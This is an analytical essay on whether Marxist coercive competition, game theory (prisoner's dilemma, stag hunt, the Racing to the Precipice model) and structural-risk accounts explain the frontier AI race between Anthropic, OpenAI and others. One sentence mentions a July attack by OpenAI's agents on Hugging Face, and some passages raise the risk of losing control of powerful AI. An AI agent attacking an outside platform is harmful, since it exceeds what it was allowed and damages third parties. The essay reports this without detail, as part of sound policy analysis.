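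During a year's delay, a rival that kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple in size, while Anthropic would still owe SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month. On these figures, competition leaves Anthropic's leaders a real choice about testing for an extra month, but much less choice about testing for an extra year.

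## Compulsion, belief and the choices of individuals

People chose every step of the AI race. Executives signed the contracts for computing power, directors approved them, and researchers accepted the jobs. Marxists can accept this and still deny that the race comes from individual choices, because they mean that other people in the same posts would have made much the same choices.

That claim needs limits, because Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could be true of a year's delay but false of a month's. How competition produces the result also matters. It can eliminate firms that hold back, penalise leaders who see the penalty coming, or change what leaders want.

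### Three ways pressure can act

Suppose there are ten labs, five cautious and five hasty, and none pays any attention to the others. If customers and investors prefer the newest model, the cautious labs run out of money, and a few years later only hasty ones are left. Competition has then shaped the industry without any lab feeling pressure from its rivals. Philosophers call this kind of explanation functional, because it explains a trait by its effects, in this case its effect on survival. To show that this had happened, a researcher would have to compare cautious labs with hasty ones that had similar money and staff, and find that caution made labs more likely to fail. There have been too few frontier labs for that. The closest case to a failed lab is Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft, and there is no sign that too much caution was the cause.

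Leaders can also respond to incentives. An executive who would rather wait goes ahead because she expects to lose too much by waiting. She would slow down once that changed, so evidence for this explanation would include a decision that followed a rival's move, or a lab that slowed once a rule bound everyone. Dario Amodei describes Anthropic's position in roughly these terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and calls for the whole industry to slow down, without promising that Anthropic will do so alone. Amodei gives up little by offering this while an agreement looks unlikely, so the offer is weak evidence until others accept it.

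Leaders may also come to want what the market rewards, as Marx suggested when he wrote of the owner's "directing motives". A founder's motives may change after years of defending her company's lead, or the company may promote people who already favoured speed. Showing that leaders' motives changed requires a record of what the same people wanted before and after, and ideally a comparison with similar people who stayed out of the industry.

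These differences would matter if governments imposed the same limit on how fast every lab could develop AI. Leaders who had only been responding to incentives would welcome the limit, but those who had come to love the race would fight it, as would the naturally hasty ones who had outlasted their cautious rivals.

### The people who started the race

The argument so far assumes that the labs already exist. The obvious objection is that particular people founded them, for reasons that had little to do with profit. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2015 Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit, and it sold no commercial product until 2020. Altman had already written that superhuman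 machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start a rival, as OpenAI's founders had started a rival to Google. They left because they wanted people to build AI more safely, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Amodei had worked on the dangers of AI since 2016. He says he is building it anyway because abstaining would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Unlike Marx's second factory owner, who was losing 12d a day, none of these people faced a threat from competition until they entered the trade.

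A Marxist can reply that belief explains who entered the race and competition explains what they then had to do. OpenAI's history supports the second claim, since the non-profit had to take investors' money within four years of its founding to stay at the frontier. But the reply concedes a lot, because without OpenAI the race might have begun years later. Google had the money and expertise to sell a chatbot before anyone else, and hurried only after ChatGPT appeared.

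The reply also does not explain the founders' fear of Google. They feared what a rival would do with the technology, and people running a non-profit can fear that as much as people running a company. Musk's early money for OpenAI was a donation, not capital in Marx's sense, so in this case the rivalry came before the accumulation.

The founders also had choices after they entered. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI, which could not see that its rival was waiting, released ChatGPT that November. The *New York Times* later reported that some of OpenAI's executives had worried about a rival releasing a chatbot first. So Anthropic's leaders made a real choice, and their company survived it, but the race started anyway.

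### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and it owed investors nothing. Formally, nobody could overrule it. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him were leaving the board.

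Most of the pressure came from the staff and from Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers. On the Monday, Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to run a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Investors also lobbied for Altman. The employees had money at stake too, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion, and buyers were unlikely to pay that if most of the staff left.

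OpenAI's directors kept their legal powers throughout, but if they had used them, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff. This is good evidence that the people who supply a lab with money and labour can undo, within days, a decision by those entitled to make it. The staff's threat to leave worked because a richer company wanted to employ them. That gave the researchers power over the directors, which fits oddly with Marx's picture of workers.

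Altman's dismissal and return are much weaker evidence about what happens to a cautious board. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information, including about safety processes. The directors also refused to explain their decision in any detail, which must have made it easier for the staff to side with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss him on the Friday and had signed the letter demanding his return by the Monday. Altman might not have returned if a few people had acted differently that weekend.

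Emmett Shear was OpenAI's chief executive for less than three days in November 2023. Earlier that year he had said he wanted AI development to slow from a speed of ten to one or two. He would have been a good test of the claim that replacement executives act much as their predecessors did, but his tenure was too short to show whether he would have slowed development.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

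Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had no seat on any board. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have owned any of its shares.

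International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, though he feared that pressure would lead to it. By his testimony, a belief about its rivals drove Anthropic in 2026, and he expected commercial pressure to cut corners to come later.

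Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, although they held similar views of the danger, so competitive pressure left each of them free to go. But Anthropic could presumably give Coxon's work to someone else, so his leaving could affect the lab mainly through what he said about it.

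His post had more than 115 million views by the following evening. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and Altman agreed with it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January for safety and security reasons.

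Coxon was not solely responsible for this. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development "in recent weeks", according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Amodei did not name Coxon in the essay and gave two other reasons for changing his mind: the speed of progress since the summer, and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's school mathematics team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety staff in late August and later posted a similar warning, with far less effect. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compares Coxon to someone who "lit a match to a growing pile" of worrying developments. Coxon probably brought forward announcements that the labs were already considering, and made them harder to take back.

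Coxon did not stop Anthropic from going public in November. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, which gives them a personal reason to want the company to keep growing. Coxon also had a financial interest in the industry, as he still owned shares in OpenAI. On 9 November he called them "blood money" and added that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) says that he reversed course a few days later and pledged to give their whole value to AI safety organisations. His hesitation to part with his stake in a company he thought was endangering everyone is one small piece of evidence about how the market shapes what people want.

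### Races that people talk into existence

Coxon also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people to justify pushing ahead. Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety, discourages cooperation and can start a real race.

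*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further and denies that there was a race when it was written. It points out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between labs and countries, and that many leading models were free to download. It also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's rhetoric nor its investment suggested that it was racing to build artificial general intelligence. If the United States raced anyway, it might convince China that it had to race too, and the prediction of a race would come true.

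Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's evidence is stronger for states than for firms. A government in a race would keep its researchers and models to itself, but firms in a race hire one another's researchers, as Anthropic hired Coxon from OpenAI, and some give models away to weaken a competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a narrower definition of a race than the one Marxists need. They define it as having a finish line, in this case AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else.

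Scott Alexander, an American blogger, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, where the country that is behind has a slightly worse version. Suppose AI makes an economy grow by 20 per cent a year and China is two years behind. America would then be about 40 per cent richer relative to China than it would otherwise be, and Alexander notes that Russia failed to overrun Ukraine with ten times its output. He thinks losing would be fatal only if AI improved itself almost overnight, and in that case he doubts that anyone could control the winner's system.

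Alexander wrote this in 2023. Amodei now says that AI has begun to help build its successors across the industry, so more people have a reason to believe in the exceptional case. But even if Alexander is right about countries, firms can't necessarily relax. Most of the early American car makers went out of business, though nobody won the car race. The pressure on Marx's factory owners doesn't depend on a finish line either.

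A belief can press on a lab from outside, as a rival's lower costs do, provided that enough others hold it and act on it. A fund manager who thinks that superintelligence is a fantasy still has a reason to buy shares in whichever lab looks closest to it, if she expects other investors to pay more for them next year. That gives every lab a reason to look close, even if its chief executive shares her doubts. Both of them have to treat what others believe as a fact, like the price of chips.

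In Marx's example, however, the pressure does not depend on belief, since the old factory loses 12d a day even if every owner in the trade is convinced that its methods are best. Pressure that rests on belief is more like a run on a bank, which stops once depositors trust the bank again. Better information could relieve such pressure if labs have been overestimating one another, or make it worse if a rival turns out to be closer than anyone thought. The labs face both kinds of pressure. They lose money when business customers switch to a better model, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence, while the fear that a competitor will build it first and misuse it is a belief.

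Some of the people who spread that belief also gain from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed certain rules, including some on copyright, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. A Marxist can fairly say that competition for profit produces some of this talk, but it did not produce Altman's 2015 email.

### Does compulsion excuse executives?

Marx said that his approach was less compatible than any other with holding individuals responsible. That goes too far when applied to the labs. People usually accept compulsion as an excuse if the threat was grave and there was no reasonable way out, and English law does not accept it for murder even then. The executives of frontier labs risk losing market share, their jobs and a great deal of money, which excuses very little if they believe that their product might kill a large part of humanity.

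They have a better defence, that refusing would do no good because someone less careful would take their place. This is a justification rather than an excuse, and it holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it and does not make everyone else go faster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts the second condition. Amodei hopes to lead by example, and he says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies become more interested in it. Thezvi objects that Anthropic is also setting an example of racing to superintelligence, and that it could set the good example from second place.

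Amodei can't rely heavily on compulsion, because he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it. If so, he is answerable for what he does, at least where competition leaves him a choice.

Competition leaves individuals more choice in some decisions than in others. Nobody forced the founders to enter the AI race. Since then, competition has been a much better excuse for refusing to delay by a year than by a month. It is almost no excuse for what executives say to governments. In Marx's example, an owner who could not afford to shorten the working day alone could still support a law that shortened it for everyone. An executive who blames competition but lobbies against a rule that would also bind his competitors loses that excuse.

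Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. That conclusion holds whether or not Amodei deserves any blame, because if competition distorts the judgement of decent executives, they are the wrong people to set the pace.

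## Game-theoretic models of an AI race

Whether Anthropic slows down depends partly on what Amodei expects the other labs to do, and their decisions depend on what they expect of Anthropic. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like these. A game-theoretic model lists the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices, which is a number for how good the result is for that player. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

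The labs may be in a game that looks much like a prisoner's dilemma from outside but is easier to escape. In July 2026 Axios described their position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

### Care or rush

Suppose two labs each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or rush it. The payoffs in this table are illustrative and do not come from any study. The first number in each pair is the first lab's payoff.

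| | Second lab takes care | Second lab rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First lab takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First lab rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second lab takes care, the first gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If the second lab rushes, the first gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. Rushing is better either way, so both labs rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will take care still does better by rushing.

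If the 4 falls to 2, perhaps because customers avoid a lab that releases a dangerous model when they can buy a safer one, a lab facing a careful rival gets 3 by taking care and only 2 by rushing. A lab facing a rival that rushes still does better by rushing. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. If a lab thinks its rival will take care with probability p, it expects 3p from taking care and 1 + p from rushing, so taking care is the better choice if p is above one half.

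Suppose next that investors punish a lab that falls behind, so that a careful lab's payoff against a rushing rival falls from 0 to −2. The lab now expects 5p − 2 from taking care, which is the better choice only if p is above three quarters. A lab that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will take care would have taken care before but will now rush, even though its attitude to its rival and its gain when both are careful haven't changed. A rich owner who makes up the careful lab's losses has the opposite effect. If the lab gets 1 instead of 0, taking care is at least as good as rushing whatever the rival does.

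An executive in either game could truthfully say that a lab would be worse off if it slowed down alone. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", which is also true in both games, since each lab gets 3 if all of them wait and 1 if all of them race. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that the others would wait. Amodei's offer to slow down with the rest of the industry suggests a stag hunt if it is sincere. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer, hoping to race while its rivals waited.

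Labs face this choice again with each new model, which can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab takes care until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A lab that rushes first gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, while a lab that stays careful gets 3 every round. If there is a one-in-three chance of another round after each one, the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average. Staying careful then gives an expected total of 4.5, and so does rushing, with 4 from the first round and an expected 0.5 from later ones. If the chance of another round is higher than one in three, a lab does better by staying careful.

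An agreement not to rush depends on the labs being able to see what their rivals are doing. If a lab could hide its rushing for two rounds, the chance of another round would have to be above about 58 per cent for the agreement to hold. The labs must also have something to lose in later rounds. A lab that expects its next model to win the race for good does not fear what its rivals will do afterwards, so the hope of AI that builds its own successors makes any agreement less stable.

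### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between any number of teams, n, to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

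Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the best possible team is 2 points ahead of the worst, while a team gains only 1 point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins, so in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

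Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team is in the same position, they all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams.

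With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, no team gains by leaving a safety level of 0.4 if the others stay there. A team that cuts its level to 0.39 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.002. But the cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in five, and this lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. The general formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. At a safety level of 0.4, 60 per cent of races end in disaster.

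With only two teams, the same formula gives complete safety. Lowering its safety level harms a team only if it wins, and a team wins half the time with one rival but only a fifth of the time with four. Each team therefore loses less, on average, by taking a risk when there are more teams.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks, because they can't win otherwise and seldom face the danger they would create. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). In the five-team example, the strongest possible team chooses 0.4 and a team with half that capability chooses 0.2.

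If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two matters, which the paper calls Δ (delta). The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses 0.6. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of at most 0.3. If it accepts defeat, it gets 0.5 with a probability of 0.6, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. It therefore has no reason to cut its precautions. The leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller, and none when it has no lead.

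The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. Extra teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

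Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. They are usually safer knowing only their own capability than knowing everyone's, but not when µ and enmity are both low. For example, with two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and to build trust, but they admit that the secrecy which reduces risk in some of their cases could make trust harder to establish.

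This result is about knowledge of capability. In the stag hunt, a lab needs to know whether its rival is taking care, and that knowledge can make everyone safer. OpenAI did not know that Anthropic had held back Claude in 2022, and not knowing did not make it more cautious. The 2013 model leaves out such misunderstandings because each team can work out from the rules how careful the others will be. Two labs that distrust each other would ideally have an inspector who could confirm each one's precautions without revealing how capable its next model was.

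Ignorance can also be dangerous between governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war because each expected to win. They don't use a mathematical model, but in terms of the care-or-rush game, the situation they describe is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is bad even for the side that gets ahead, which may lose control of what it has built.

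### When competition hurts the competitors

Firms can also damage their own profits by competing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this with a model of companies that use AI to replace workers. A company that replaces a worker saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, including on products from that industry. The companies all sell the same product at the same price, so they share the lost sales equally.

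Suppose an industry has seven companies, each employing 100 workers at $1,000 a week. AI can do a worker's job for $300 a week, so each replacement saves $700. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage from another job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $700 in this industry, so the industry loses $350 of sales. The company that replaced the worker loses only $50 of those sales. Companies automate the easiest jobs first, and fitting AI into the work costs $5 a week for the first job, $15 for the second, $25 for the third, and so on. These proportions match those in the paper's charts.

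Each company keeps replacing workers as long as fitting AI into the next job costs less than $650, which is the $700 saving minus its $50 share of the lost sales. It stops at 65 workers. If the seven companies decided together, they would subtract the full $350 in lost sales and each stop at 35, as a monopolist would. Automation would then add $6,125 a week to each company's profit, compared with $1,625 when they decide separately. With very many companies, each would replace 70 workers and gain nothing.

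In this example the companies still gain from automation, but less than they could. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if fitting AI into the work costs nothing and the saving is smaller than the lost sales. If AI costs $700 a worker, a company saves $300 for each worker it replaces, and the industry loses $350 in sales. With two companies, each does $125 per worker better by automating, whatever the other does. But if both automate, each is $50 per worker worse off than if neither had.

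In this model, better AI makes the outcome worse. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each company also hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster, but because they all automate, none of them gains any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Something similar happens in Marx's example, where the factory owners go back to earning 12d a day once they have all adopted the new method.

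Most remedies fail because they don't change what a company gains by replacing one more worker. A universal basic income gives people money to spend whether or not they lose their jobs, and a tax on profits takes the same share of whatever a company earns. A voluntary agreement would work if every company joined and kept to it, but each would gain by cheating. If only four of the seven companies agreed, they would each replace 50 workers while the others went on replacing 65. The paper recommends a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on the other companies. In the seven-company example, the tax is $300 a week and would bring every company down to 35.

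Ganz writes in Unpopular Front that the paper puts Marx's idea of coercive competition into the language of conventional economics. He also notes that its concern with lost wages is closer to Keynes, since Marx's account of crisis depended on his theory of value. The model does resemble Marx's account in that sensible decisions by each firm add up to a bad result for all of them. But in the basic version, rivals do not force a company to do anything, since it replaces 65 workers whether they replace none or all of theirs. Marx's second factory owner, by contrast, has to change his methods because the first has already changed his. Companies in the basic model replace workers because they gain from it, not because their rivals threaten them, so the model is not an example of Crotty's coerced investment.

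The assumption that workers spend half their income in their own industry is also hard to believe for most industries. People who work for law firms, for example, don't spend much on lawyers. The assumption is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but the basic model leaves out what owners do with their extra profits. The paper shows that the problem shrinks if owners spend some of the money in the same market. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, companies would even automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers are unlikely to find such jobs, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large, lasting losses of income.

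Even if the model forecasts jobs poorly, it partly resembles the frontier labs' situation. A lab that releases a risky model early gets all the extra sales. If the model causes an accident, the public may lose trust in every lab, or governments may restrict them all, so the lab bears only part of the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same idea in its model.

### Where the payoffs come from

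A Marxist can accept all this mathematics and still object that it takes the payoffs and the players as given. In the care-or-rush game, changing one payoff from 0 to −2 raised the confidence a lab needed from one half to three quarters. The game doesn't explain why investors could make that change, why the labs need investors, or why several companies are developing the technology instead of one public body. Marx's theory is an attempt to answer questions like these.

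It also suggests how the payoffs might change over time. A lab that has promised to pay for years of computing power loses more by falling behind than one that can cut its costs. If the labs keep signing larger contracts, the −2 should become −3 or −4, and each lab should need more confidence in its rivals. At −4, care is the better choice only if the probability is above five sixths. So a Marxist can predict that restraint will become harder as the labs expand, even if their leaders grow more worried about safety. A modeller could add the contracts to the game, but the mathematics alone gives no reason to look for them.

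The 2013 model also doesn't explain where enmity comes from. A team that would go bankrupt if its rival won might act as if it hated that rival, even if the two teams were friends, so competition for survival could explain some of the enmity. It probably doesn't explain all of it. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and few people would consider losing their company as bad as a disaster that might kill them. An executive who acts as if it were must doubt the danger or, like Altman with Google in 2015, fear what the rival would do with powerful AI.

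Some Marxists have tried to build the missing parts into their models. In *Analytical Marxism*, a collection he edited, Roemer (1986) describes a model in which people start with preferences and unequal amounts of property, and become workers or employers by making the best of what they own. This shows that a rational-choice model can explain some of its players' positions. It still takes their preferences as given, though Roemer acknowledges that Marxists think society shapes those too.

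Game theory can also help Marxists, who often infer recklessness from competition alone. Booth and Cooney do this when they write about AI, and Ganz says chief executives "can't help themselves". Two competing labs can both be careful if they are in a stag hunt and trust each other enough, or if they expect to interact again and can see each other's conduct. A Marxist who thinks that labs can't restrain themselves has to argue that these conditions don't hold. That may well be true, but it depends on the labs' payoffs and what they know about each other, and it doesn't follow from their being capitalist companies.

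Marx's example of the working day, in which an owner who alone cuts the day to 10 hours makes no profit, can be modelled as a game. If every factory agreed to the cut and the price of an article rose to 13.2d, an owner who secretly kept to 12 hours could sell 12 articles and make a profit of 26.4d, instead of the 12d he would make by keeping his word. If the owners cared enough about profit, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if they all preferred the shorter day, so they would need a law with inspectors. A promise might have been enough if the extra articles had been hard to sell, or if the best workers had left any factory that broke the agreement.

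### Elster against Cohen

Marxists debated game theory long before the AI race. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued that Marxists relied too much on functional explanation, which explains something by its effects, and had neglected game theory, which suited many of their questions. His main opponent was the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended functional explanation in a book on Marx's theory of history. Roemer's collection includes essays by both.

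Cohen argued that Marx's theory of history makes no sense without functional explanation. Marx held that a society's economic relations, such as who owns the factories, strongly affect how fast its technology develops, and also that its level of technology explains those relations. To make the two claims consistent, Cohen read Marx as saying that a society has the economic relations it does because they help its technology develop. In the same way, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. This explanation relies on a fact that was true before birds had hollow bones, that such bones would help them fly, so it doesn't require an effect to come before its cause.

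Elster objected that Marxists often find somebody who benefits from a situation and assume that the benefit explains it. One of his examples is the hostility between English and Irish workers in Marx's time. It helped employers by dividing the workforce, and Marx wrote that the ruling classes kept it alive through the press and the pulpit. Elster thought it more likely that the English workers' prejudice came from their own frustration and that employers only benefited from it. He distinguished dividing people in order to rule them from benefiting from a division that one did not cause.

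AI labs may benefit from public fear of China, since it helps them argue against regulation, but it doesn't follow that they created the fear or that it exists because it helps them. A Marxist who claims either needs evidence of how the benefit produces the fear, such as a record of labs paying for campaigns that changed people's minds.

Elster wanted Marxists to replace such explanations with ones that start from individuals. His example is the trade union. Every worker benefits from a successful strike, including those who stay at work, so joining looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Elster offered three explanations of why workers join anyway. They may expect to deal with each other for a long time, like the labs in the repeated game. They may come to care about each other, which can turn the dilemma into an Assurance Game, or stag hunt. Or they may not be fully rational. He preferred to explain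 behavior by self-interest first and by irrationality only as a last resort.

Cohen replied that one can know that something explains an event without knowing how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still know that a match lit because somebody struck it. Before Darwin, people could reasonably think that animals had certain features because those features were useful, although they could not say how this came about. Cohen also thought that game theory addressed questions that were secondary in Marx's theory. It could help explain the tactics of class struggle and why one side won a particular battle, but not why capitalism replaced feudalism.

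Elster accepted that Cohen's defence was hard to fault in principle, but said that in practice Cohen needed a general law that societies adopt whichever economic relations best develop their technology. There were too few cases to establish such a law, he said, since the rise of capitalism seemed to be the only one of its kind. Cohen admitted that he had no good account of how technology selects the economic relations that suit it. Roemer says in his introduction that the two agreed that individuals' rational behaviour is important, but disagreed on whether one has to understand how it produces an event before claiming to have explained that event.

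The Marxist explanation avoids most of this difficulty because it can specify how competition affects a lab. If a lab falls behind, customers leave, investors refuse to fund it, and the people in charge respond. Cohen used competition to show how a functional explanation might work. If larger factories are cheaper to run, firms that happen to build them will survive, even if their managers only wanted the prestige. A Marxist who says that labs race because their rivals threaten them can therefore meet Elster's demand. A Marxist who says that the race exists because capitalism needs somewhere to invest will find this much harder, because they have to show how that need affects the people who make the decisions.

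Elster also doubted that competition selects firms as reliably as nature selects animals, because a firm's environment usually changes before the firm can adapt to it. This is a serious problem for AI labs. The best strategy in 2023 was to release a chatbot the public would like, and by 2026 it was to sell programming tools to businesses. A lab that adapted perfectly to the first market could have been in trouble in the second, as OpenAI briefly was.

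Some Marxists objected to Elster's methodological individualism, which explains social events by the actions and beliefs of individuals. Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, attacked Elster for claiming that Marx himself thought this way, and *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) calls methodological individualism a dogma. Game-theoretic models of the AI race are less individualist than Elster wanted, because they treat a whole lab as one player. OpenAI did not act as one player in November 2023, when its directors, staff and largest investor all wanted different things. Elster allowed for this when he wrote that a firm's decisions may result from internal bargaining and need not be rational.

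Elster also acknowledged the limits of game theory. He asked why companies might look for labour-saving inventions in particular when wages rise. The search is worthwhile if other companies are not looking, because wages will keep rising. If the others are looking, they will need fewer workers, wages will stop rising, and the search is a waste of money. Every company is as clever as the others, so none can count on being the only one to see this. Elster concluded that game theory could not predict what they would do, and that only a study of how companies behaved could explain it.

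## Structural-risk accounts

Elster doubted that anyone could predict from theory alone what competing companies would do. Some political scientists and AI researchers also start from cases, and examine the situations decision-makers faced. They call the dangers that arise from such situations structural risks.

### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so the remedies target that step too, through codes of ethics, better engineering or punishment for the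 culprit.

Their main example is the early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough to brake, but that Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed these pressures.

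Changing one person's behaviour could prevent a harm that is purely an accident or a crime. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many other situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Marxists similarly argue that if a more careful executive replaced the current one, they would soon make much the same decisions.

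The Uber case shows how competition can influence people far below senior management. It is weaker evidence that other people would have done the same. Several companies were testing self-driving cars at the time, and Uber's was the first to kill a pedestrian, so the pressure they shared did not have the same result at every company.

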